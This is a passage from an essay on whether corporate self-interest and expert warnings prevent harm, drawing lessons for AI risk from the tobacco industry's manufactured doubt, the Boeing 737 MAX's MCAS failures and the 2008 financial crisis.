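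In public, however, the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They made this claim in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which they published in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954, after the Plaza Hotel meeting of December 1953. They also promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and announced a committee to fund research. That spring a vice-president of Philip Morris said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was harming its customers. Jensen Huang's promise never to ship unsafe products sounds very similar. Huang may well be sincere, but listeners in 1954 had no way to tell whether Philip Morris was.

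The committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the next four decades. Much of the science was good, but much of it was about how cancer works in general and couldn't have settled whether cigarettes caused it. Historians call this method manufactured doubt. A company pays for research, says it is unfinished, and treats every remaining uncertainty as a reason to wait. Very little of this requires an outright lie. A 1969 Brown & Williamson document said that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

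In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, scientists at Philip Morris, found in their own experiments that rats would repeatedly press a lever for nicotine. They recognized the danger and told management, which made them withdraw a paper and then closed their laboratory. The warning had reached the people with the power to stop selling cigarettes, but they didn't want to stop.

### Fisher's objections

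The best-known sceptic outside the companies was Ronald Fisher, perhaps the most important statistician of the twentieth century. He argued in 1957 and 1958 that the studies had shown only a correlation, and that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. As evidence that genes affect smoking, he showed that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. He also pointed out that in Doll and Hill's own data, the cancer patients reported inhaling slightly less often than the other patients.

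These were real objections and deserved an answer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave one in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *R*, and that a fraction *p* of smokers and a smaller fraction *q* of non-smokers carry it. Smokers will then get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by a factor of

(1 + *p*(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*R* − 1)).

This factor can't exceed *p*/*q*, however large *R* is. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. That would be impossible if 12 percent of non-smokers carried it, because more than 100 percent of smokers would have to carry it too. Fisher's twin data didn't suggest anything close to a ninefold difference. Genes also couldn't explain why lung cancer had risen so steeply within a few decades, or why smokers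 who quit had a lower risk than those who carried on. A later American study of about a million people found that the risk rose with deeper inhaling.

Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. Yudkowsky and Soares use him as an example of a brilliant man deceiving himself, which may be right. His fee is probably not the whole explanation, because he had attacked other people's statistics for decades without pay. A company that wants to cast doubt on evidence can hire a scientist who already disputes it, without corrupting anyone.

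In January 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies had been allowed to object to candidates for the committee, and half of its ten members smoked, so it was hard to dismiss the committee as biased against smoking.

### Forty years of winning in court

By the self-interest argument, lawsuits should have ruined the tobacco companies soon after that. Smokers had been suing since 1954. A ninefold risk means that smoking causes about eight in nine lung cancers among smokers, which easily meets the courts' "more likely than not" standard. Lead victims never had evidence nearly as good. But the companies spent heavily on lawyers and told juries that smokers had chosen to smoke, and for about four decades they didn't pay a smoker any damages. The warning label that Congress required from 1966 probably helped them, because it let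 them argue that smokers knew the risk.

The historian Robert Proctor has estimated that tobacco companies make about a cent of profit on each cigarette and that about one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked, which is $10,000 of profit per death. The companies have no financial reason to stop selling cigarettes as long as each death costs them less than that, and for forty years a death cost them almost nothing apart from legal fees.

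This changed in the 1990s, when states, which couldn't be blamed for choosing to smoke, sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. In 1994, soon after seven tobacco chief executives told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, the press and a university professor received internal Brown & Williamson papers that a paralegal had copied. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and close the Council for Tobacco Research. That is about $8 billion a year, or roughly $19,000 for each of the approximately 440,000 Americans who were dying from smoking each year.

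The tobacco companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once, so smokers paid much of the bill. The delay also made the settlement a weak deterrent, because three cents set aside in 1954 would cover a dollar due in 1998 at 8 percent interest.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. An appeals court had already decided that the government couldn't make them hand over past profits, so the main penalty was an order to publish corrections. The first appeared in 2017.

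Historians have argued in court about how much deception mattered. Those who testified for the tobacco companies said that smokers had known the risks all along. In a 1954 poll, about 90 percent of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only around 40 percent believed that it did. Proctor, who testified against the companies, thinks their spending created this gap. Some of it was surely wishful thinking by people who liked smoking, but nobody can say exactly how much.

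### The five features, and two different failures

| Feature | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm bearer | Workers in the plants; then the general public, especially children | Mainly customers, many of them addicted before they fell ill; also people near them |
| Delay | Days or weeks in the plants; years or decades from exhaust | Usually 20 years or more |
| Traceability | Easy in the plants; very hard for exhaust, because nearly everyone had lead in their blood | Good for scientists from 1950; of little use to victims in court until the 1990s |
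| Survivability | Society could learn and change, but the exposed children did not recover | Society could learn and change, and smokers who quit in time avoided much of the risk |
| Test fidelity | Poor: ventilated cages, short studies and contaminated comparisons | Fair inside the companies; poor for the public, who relied on misleading tar ratings |

From the late 1960s, American officials measured a cigarette's tar with a machine that puffed on it in a fixed way. Companies made "light" cigarettes with tiny holes near the filter, which let in air and gave a low reading. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and drew harder to get their nicotine, so they took in much more tar than the machine did. Kessler found that the companies had known this.

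Tobacco companies also responded to the fear of cancer by selling light and filtered cigarettes. In the early 1950s, Kent advertised its filter, which contained asbestos, as a health protection. Customers were willing to pay for safety but couldn't tell whether they were getting it. In the 1970s, the threat of lawsuits, which is supposed to encourage safer products, helped keep one off the market. The Liggett company developed a cigarette that produced fewer tumours in mice, then dropped it, partly because its lawyers feared that selling a safer cigarette would mean admitting that the others were dangerous.

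With leaded gasoline, the people who understood the danger were mostly outsiders. Hamilton and Henderson had no power to stop the sales, and the Surgeon General had very little. Inside Ethyl, Midgley and Kehoe may have honestly believed that the exhaust was safe, so hiring more people like them wouldn't have helped. With cigarettes, the companies' own scientists understood the danger, and their employers paid for a public campaign to deny it. Better scientists would only have warned the companies sooner, and the companies would have ignored them. Giving independent experts the money to investigate and the authority to halt sales is a defence against the first failure. The second requires a way to get knowledge out of the company, such as whistleblower protection or a court order to open its files.

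Unlike a toaster that catches fire, leaded gasoline and cigarettes still did what customers bought them to do while causing harm. Leaded gasoline gave drivers smooth, powerful engines and cigarettes delivered nicotine, so the harm didn't come with a complaint about how the product performed.

### The optimist's reply

An optimist can accept all of this and still not be very worried about AI. Lead and tobacco did their damage slowly. They harmed many people but left society intact, and average American life expectancy rose through most of the period. Scientists eventually found both problems. Children's blood lead levels fell by more than half from their peak within a generation, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in 2022. On this view, society made bad mistakes and corrected them, and it could do the same with AI.

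The reply works well against anyone who cites leaded gasoline as evidence that AI will kill everyone, since lead came nowhere near doing that. It gives less support to the arguments from self-interest and vigilance, because companies and their engineers did little to correct the problems. A geochemist dating meteorites showed that the accepted natural level of lead was wrong, and hospital researchers found the link between smoking and cancer. Regulators and judges forced the lead out of American gasoline. Published science, taxes, advertising limits, bans on indoor smoking and lawsuits together reduced smoking. Carmakers and tobacco companies responded to prices and rules that other people had to set.

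The correction was also slow. Henderson accurately described the problem with leaded gasoline in 1925, and the first federal limit came 48 years later. Americans could recover from such a slow response only because the delay, while harming more people each year, did not take away anyone's ability to stop.

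## The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Optimists can fairly object that lead and tobacco are easy cases for their critics, because the harm took decades to appear. An airliner crash is sudden, everybody knows who built the plane, and a reputation for crashes badly hurts sales. If self-interest and good engineering protect people anywhere, they should do so in aviation. They usually do, but they did not prevent these two crashes.

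### Old plane, new engines

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told his staff that Boeing would probably respond with a completely new plane. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing was selling a 737 with new engines instead. One analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

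These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the fullest account of what happened inside Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on the company but draws on about 600,000 pages of records.

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground. The MAX's new engines were too big to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which changed how the plane handled with its nose high. The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. In a steep test turn at a high angle of attack, pilots felt the control column slacken, although the rules require a smooth resistance. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve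 the problem, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down during an ordinary climb. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS would activate again a few seconds later.

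In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS stronger to improve the plane's handling at low speed, allowing it to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down at a time instead of 0.6. The stabilizer's full range in that direction was just under 5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations would take it to or near its limit. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

### What pilots and the regulator knew

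Airlines prefer planes that their pilots can fly without expensive retraining, and Boeing promised that 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

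In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, emphasizing that it was a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers had approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials agreed without knowing that MCAS had been strengthened. The committee couldn't establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

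Boeing denies that it hid MCAS and says its employees repeatedly told regulators and airlines about the system by name. They seem to have done so, but the FAA still didn't understand what it was approving, and most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups of officials. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special study, which would probably have found the danger.

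### Five warnings

Boeing's own staff noticed a good deal, as the committee's findings show.

| When | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, and apparently never told the FAA |
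| February 2013 | An engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading as a check on the measured one | Managers refused because of the cost and the risk of triggering simulator training |
| December 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, engineers asked about false sensor readings and repeated activations | Test pilots discounted the first concern, and a colleague answered the second with "I don't think this is safety" |
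| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, wrote that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane | A manager met him five weeks later, and Boeing went on increasing production |

Pierson worried about the factory, not MCAS. But the 2015 and 2016 questions identified the main flaws behind both crashes at least two years in advance.

The people who dismissed those questions weren't necessarily careless. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would recognize and respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. If pilots did respond that quickly, a false activation would be a nuisance, and several in a row would be no worse than one, as Boeing concluded. The 2012 simulator test was direct evidence against the assumption. But most later checks relied on the same assumption, so more reviewers wouldn't have helped unless one of them had questioned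 it.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS and was the person best placed to connect the separate facts about its risks. He told the committee that he hadn't known at the time about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the 10-second test. He relied on his engineers' advice, although none of them formally reported to him. Boeing had rewarded him with stock options after the MAX's first flight for keeping to the schedule. By the time of the first crash, he and the head of the MAX program had both moved to other jobs at the company.

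### Certification by the company's own employees

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, whom it calls authorized representatives. Boeing pays its representatives, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they check a design. This arrangement is defensible because they know the plane far better than an outsider could, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them.

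The arrangement should have helped warnings get out of the company. At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, another raised the danger of false sensor readings with colleagues at Boeing but didn't tell the FAA. No rule required any of them to do so. In a survey Boeing ran that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

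The international reviewers also found signs of such pressure. They concluded that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents didn't believe that the agency would address safety concerns.

### A near miss and a crash

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly installed sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots struggled with it until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the stabilizer. This saved the plane, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the stabilizer's power.

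Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency.

Boeing and the FAA suspected MCAS almost immediately. Within ten days both had reminded pilots how to cut the power to a runaway stabilizer, but neither message mentioned MCAS. The FAA had mentioned the system in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked. Later that month Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that new software might be ready in about six weeks.

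### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after estimating in December 2018 that, if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be a fatal crash about every two years. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the expected 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes.

The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and the fleet was still small. The FAA's figures of fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years imply one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 planes flying for seven months make up roughly 230 aircraft-years, so on those figures the chance of another crash before the fix was only about 2.4 percent. An official could look at that and decide that a reminder to pilots was enough for the time being.

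The estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. Of the two crews that had already faced the problem on the Lion Air plane, one had crashed and the other had recovered with the help of a third pilot. Two cases prove very little, but a failure rate of 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100 would raise the expected number of crashes before July from 0.024 to 1.2. The 10-second test also pointed to a much higher failure rate, but Boeing had not shared that result.

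The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee in 2019 that he had not seen the discoveries after the Lion Air crash as warning signs, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff. This crew did cut the power to the stabilizer, as the FAA had advised. But the engines were still at high power, and the plane was by then flying too fast for the pilots to turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The plane crashed six minutes into its flight, killing all 157 people on board.

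China and many other countries grounded the MAX within two days of the second crash. The FAA said it had no basis to ground the plane, then did so on 13 March after Boeing showed it how closely the two flights matched. By then 387 were in service, and Boeing had delivered nearly 150 of them since the first crash.

### What Boeing paid

The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. Moody's had estimated that the company made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the cost equaled the profit on at least 1,250 planes.

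By comparison, the Southwest discount would have cost at most about $400 million, or roughly 2 percent of $19 billion. If Boeing's managers had put the chance of such a disaster above 2 percent, and simulator training would have prevented it, self-interest alone should have led them to accept the training. The real threshold was higher, because other airlines also disliked simulators and some might have bought from Airbus. Still, the dangerous plane seems to have cost Boeing far more than it saved, as the self-interest argument assumes, but the people making the decisions apparently didn't know the plane was dangerous.

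The market was also slow to react. Boeing's shares were worth $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 shortly before the Ethiopian one. Investors evidently didn't expect the first crash to matter much, so a manager watching the share price would have felt no pressure to ground the fleet.

The criminal case added fairly little to what Boeing paid. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and reformed. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The agreement had two days left to run, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by a lawyer for the victims' families. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected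 the plea deal.

After a change of government, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down the $1.1 billion deal that replaced it: $444.5 million for the families, $455 million for Boeing's own safety and compliance programs, and a $243.6 million fine. Judge Reed O'Connor had said Boeing's crime might be the deadliest by a corporation in American history. He thought the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability, but ruled in November 2025 that he had no power to block it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026.

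Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Civil cases continued, and in the summer of 2026 Boeing was preparing for a third damages trial over the Ethiopian crash, as Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reported.

### Did the safeguards fail or work?

Incentives and experts failed on the MAX under conditions that looked nearly ideal but were a little worse. The passengers bore the harm, but Boeing's customers were the airlines, which wanted less training. The harm was sudden, but it came more than two years after the decision to strengthen MCAS, when the managers responsible had already moved on. Simulator tests also predicted real emergencies poorly. Boeing admitted after the first crash that it had never tested pilots in a simulator on the combination of failures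 that could set off MCAS by mistake. The case shows that an industry can have quick, traceable and expensive accidents and still miss a danger that its own engineers have described in writing, but it doesn't show that good feedback is useless.

Optimists can reply that the feedback worked. Two crashes led to a worldwide grounding and a redesign. Boeing had begun work on new software before the second crash. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and Boeing reversed its policy and recommended simulator training. The MAX had no fatal crash in its first four years back in service. It was grounded less than five months after its first crash, whereas leaded gasoline stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings.

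This is a good reply, and one aircraft is a poor reason to call aviation's safety system a failure, but the correction was narrower than it sounds. The panel that blew out in 2024 came loose because the factory had left out its bolts, the kind of mistake Pierson had worried about in 2018. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, about a quarter of what the company used to make on one MAX. The proposed fine was for safety violations, some of them connected with that accident, and for interfering with the independence of safety officials.

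The optimistic reading also depends on society surviving the accident. Boeing learned little about MCAS from the crashes, since its staff had asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activations in 2016. After the crashes, regulators, airlines and Boeing's managers became willing to act on those concerns. They could do so only because they still existed, investigators had wreckage to examine, and passengers had other planes to fly in meanwhile.

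MCAS misfired on three flights before the FAA grounded the plane. The first landed, but its pilots left the vital detail out of the log. After the second crashed, officials reminded crews of a procedure and waited for new software. The industry had time to learn from repeated failures because each crash killed only the people on one plane. If another technology's first failure left nobody able to try again, its safety would depend entirely on what people did beforehand. Before the MAX failures, Boeing had noticed the problem, decided it wasn't a safety issue and delivered the planes.

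## Financial crises

On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Alan Greenspan told a House of Representatives committee that he was "in a state of shocked disbelief". As head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, he had counted on lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), he called financial firms' monitoring of one another a central pillar of stable markets and said it had failed.

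Greenspan was applying the self-interest argument to banks, and he had good grounds for it. A bank that lends carelessly can lose its own money. According to the U.S. Congress transcript of the hearing, he said that loan officers knew far more about their borrowers than the Fed's best regulators did, and that he had seen forty years of evidence that the system worked. The banks ruined themselves in 2008, whereas lead, tobacco and the 737 MAX mainly hurt other people.

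Greenspan withdrew only part of his argument. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked Greenspan whether he had been wrong, Greenspan answered, "Partially." He still thought most derivatives, the contracts firms use to pass risks to one another, were working well. He predicted that frightened investors would restrain the markets more than any new regulation would. But he admitted he had found a flaw in his picture of how the world works, and that he still didn't fully understand why the banks had failed to protect themselves.

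### How bad home loans spread

A bank that lends to a home buyer and waits 30 years to be repaid has a good reason to check whether the buyer can pay. Securitisation weakens that reason. The lender sells the loan to an investment bank, which pools it with thousands of others and sells bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. Greenspan said many firms expected to sell their loans so quickly that they never put their shareholders' money at risk, and so had no incentive to check the quality of what they sold. Many of these loans were "subprime", meaning they went to people with poor credit records.

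The investment bank divided each pool into layers. The first defaults reduced payments to the bottom layer, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies, which grade bonds for risk, therefore gave the top layers their best grade, AAA, even when the loans in the pool were poor. Banks then pooled the lower layers of many such bonds, divided the new pool into layers, and got AAA ratings for most of it.

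This can work well if one borrower's default has little bearing on whether another defaults. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that the top layer loses money is less than 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the defaults depend on national house prices. If prices hold up, which has a 90 percent chance of happening, each loan has a 5 percent chance of default. If prices fall everywhere, which has a 10 percent chance, each loan's chance of default rises to 55 percent. Each loan still has a 10 percent chance of default overall, but the top layer now loses money almost every time prices fall. Its risk of loss is therefore about 1 in 10, more than a hundred times higher than before. An analyst could judge the risk of every loan correctly and still be wrong about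 the risk of the bond.

Banks had kept many of the top layers for themselves, because they looked safe and paid slightly more than other safe investments. Firms such as the insurer AIG had also sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a bond defaults. When house prices fell, the losses reached many firms at once. Nobody outside a firm could tell how much it had lost, so lenders became afraid to lend to any of them.

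### Why years of profit looked like safety

While house prices were rising, even borrowers who couldn't afford their loans seldom defaulted, because they could sell the house at a profit or refinance. Easy lending also pushed prices up, so the loans contributed to the boom that hid their faults. Greenspan said that the world's most sophisticated investors had mistaken the bonds for a "steal".

The banks' computer models had the same flaw. Greenspan told the committee that their data generally covered only the previous two decades, which he called "a period of euphoria". A disaster that happens on average once in 30 years has about an even chance of not appearing in 20 years of data ((29/30)^20 ≈ 0.51). If it doesn't appear, checking the model more carefully against those 20 years won't reveal the risk.

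The banks' accounts gave no better warning. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) followed 95 mostly large American banks. None lost money in 2006, and none was close to the regulatory minimum on the main measure of financial cushion. Two years later, 18 had disappeared from the stock market, 12 through takeovers and six through bankruptcy or failure to meet the exchange's rules.

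### Did the bankers know?

The crisis resembles tobacco if bankers knew the bonds they sold were bad, but looks more like Midgley and leaded gasoline if they thought the bonds were safe. Economists have tried to find out which was true by looking at what bankers did with their own money.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz asked whether banks did better when their chief executives had more to lose. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in their bank worth eight times a year's pay. The researchers measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1 percent and compared this with the bank's returns from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for differences such as the bank's size.

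Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and stock options, which critics often blame, didn't predict worse results once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences. The chief executives also mostly kept their shares during the crisis, and a search of their filings found no trades that would have protected them from a fall in the share price. They lost $31.5 million each on average, though the median loss was about $5 million. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that these executives took risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders.

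Chief executives might not have known what their traders knew. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) therefore examines middle managers who worked with mortgage bonds. The researchers took 400 names from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006 and used public records to trace every home those people bought or sold. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who followed companies outside housing and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

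Managers who expected the crash should at least have avoided buying second homes. But in 2005 the mortgage-bond managers made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Their trading also did worse than the analysts' over the whole decade. Managers at firms that sold the bonds did even worse than those at firms that bought them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew better.

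The mortgage-bond managers had received bigger pay rises than the analysts, which might explain some of the buying. But Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers spent more cautiously relative to their incomes, as people should if they expect their bonuses to stop. The study couldn't show what the managers thought about subprime borrowers in particular, or whether they had protected themselves with other investments. It is still good evidence that most of them didn't expect a general collapse in house prices.

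Some people at the top seem to have been just as confident. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the part of AIG that sold credit default swaps, told investors it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario "that would see us losing $1" on the swaps. The government had to rescue AIG thirteen months later.

### What the executives had already taken home

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue in *The Wages of Failure* that people who point to executives' losses overlook the money those executives had already taken out. They added up cash bonuses and share sales since 2000 for the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, another investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost about $930 million on paper when his shares became worthless, but he had taken out about $520 million over that period.

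Bear Stearns's five executives took out a total of about $1.4 billion, and Lehman's took out about $1 billion. After subtracting the initial value of the executives' holdings, Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that the Bear Stearns group gained more than $650 million and the Lehman group more than $400 million. Neither bank took back any bonuses. Shareholders who kept their shares for the whole period lost most of their money.

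An executive can lose a fortune in a crash and still have had a good reason to risk it. Suppose a strategy earns a $40 billion bank an extra $1 billion in a normal year, with a 5 percent chance each year of destroying it. Shareholders gain $0.95 billion a year on average and lose $2 billion, so they should refuse. The chief executive owns $40 million of the shares and gets an extra $5 million bonus in each normal year. He or she gains $4.75 million a year on average and loses $2 million, and so should accept.

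Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim to have shown that bankers reasoned this way. They grant that executives who kept so many shares can't have expected a collapse soon, and that simple overconfidence would have led to the same decisions. The two explanations also overlap, because someone who earns a large bonus as long as a bond looks safe has little reason to examine it closely and may sincerely believe it is safe. On the whole, the evidence favours the view that bankers were honestly mistaken about the crash, and that their pay gave them little incentive to discover the mistake.

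The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management is a clearer test, because its partners had most of their own wealth in it. They included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997 for work on pricing financial risk. The fund bet that the prices of similar bonds in many countries would move closer together, and it earned more than 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion to outside investors and kept their own money in. The fund then held about $125 billion of investments on less than $5 billion of capital, so a 4 percent fall in the value of its investments would wipe out its capital.

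In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debts, and frightened investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought safe ones. The fund's bets, which had looked unrelated, lost money together. It lost more than $4 billion within weeks, including nearly all of the partners' stake, and 14 banks and brokerages put in $3.6 billion to prevent a wider panic. Lehman, one of the rescuers, failed ten years later after making a similar mistake about American housing.

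### Expecting a rescue, and keeping up with rivals

A bank's shareholders can lose only what they have invested, which is the judgment-proof problem again. Its lenders normally offset some of this problem, because they bear the remaining losses and charge a risky bank more. Suppose lenders see a 2 percent chance each year that a bank will fail and repay only half of what it owes. They should ask for about one extra percentage point of interest, or $5 billion a year on $500 billion of borrowing. If they expect the government to repay them, the bank can take the same risk without paying that extra interest.

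This had gone furthest at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that Congress had created to buy home loans. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, testified alongside Greenspan that investors treated the companies' debt almost like the government's own. So Fannie and Freddie could borrow very cheaply and buy other investments with the money. Snow had asked Congress for a stronger regulator in 2003 and 2005. The government took over both companies in September 2008.

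Investment banks had no such tie to the government, but in March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, and Bear's lenders were repaid. Some of Lehman's lenders presumably expected the same, but the government let Lehman fail. The panic that followed led Congress to approve $700 billion to support the financial system. That must have given lenders more reason to expect a rescue in the next crisis.

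Competition pushed banks in the same direction. A bank that refused to deal in subprime loans in 2004 would have reported lower profits than its rivals for about three years before anyone could see it was right. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that some chief executives may have feared for their jobs if they didn't grow. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He resigned that November after huge losses. As in the models of companies racing to build AI, a firm that held back would have lost business without removing the danger to everyone.

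A few firms did reduce their risk. Goldman Sachs began cutting its exposure to subprime loans in December 2006, after its mortgage desk had lost money for several days in a row. Greenspan had expected self-interest to make firms act this way, and it protected Goldman's shareholders. But Goldman cut its exposure partly by selling the risk to other investors, and it later paid $550 million to settle charges that it had misled the buyers in one of those deals.

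### The warnings

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. Its six Democratic appointees concluded in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable. The chairman, Phil Angelides, said that financial leaders and regulators had "ignored warnings", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*, and the commission collected several examples.

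Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, found in 2006 that about 60 percent of the home loans the bank was buying from certain lenders didn't meet its standards. He warned managers repeatedly, and in November 2007 he emailed the bank's top executives. Bowen told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that after his warnings he went from supervising 220 people to supervising two. Citigroup said it had investigated his claims and changed its reviews. At Lehman, the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, argued against taking so much risk, and the bank moved her to a job dealing with regulators.

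Clayton Holdings also warned banks, which hired it to check samples of loans before buying them. It reviewed about 900,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007 and found that 28 percent failed to meet the required standards. The banks accepted 39 percent of those loans anyway, or roughly one in nine of all the loans checked. A bank could also use a bad report to get a lower price for the loans and then sell them on without telling investors what Clayton had found.

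Rating agencies were supposed to protect investors, but the bank selling a bond paid for its rating and could take its business to another agency. Eric Kolchinsky, a manager at the rating agency Moody's, learned in September 2007 that his colleagues were about to downgrade many subprime bonds. His own group was still using the old grades to rate new investments built from them. According to his testimony to Congress, his boss wouldn't act, so he went to someone more senior, who changed the procedure. About a month later the company moved him out of the job. The change came after the boom had ended, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

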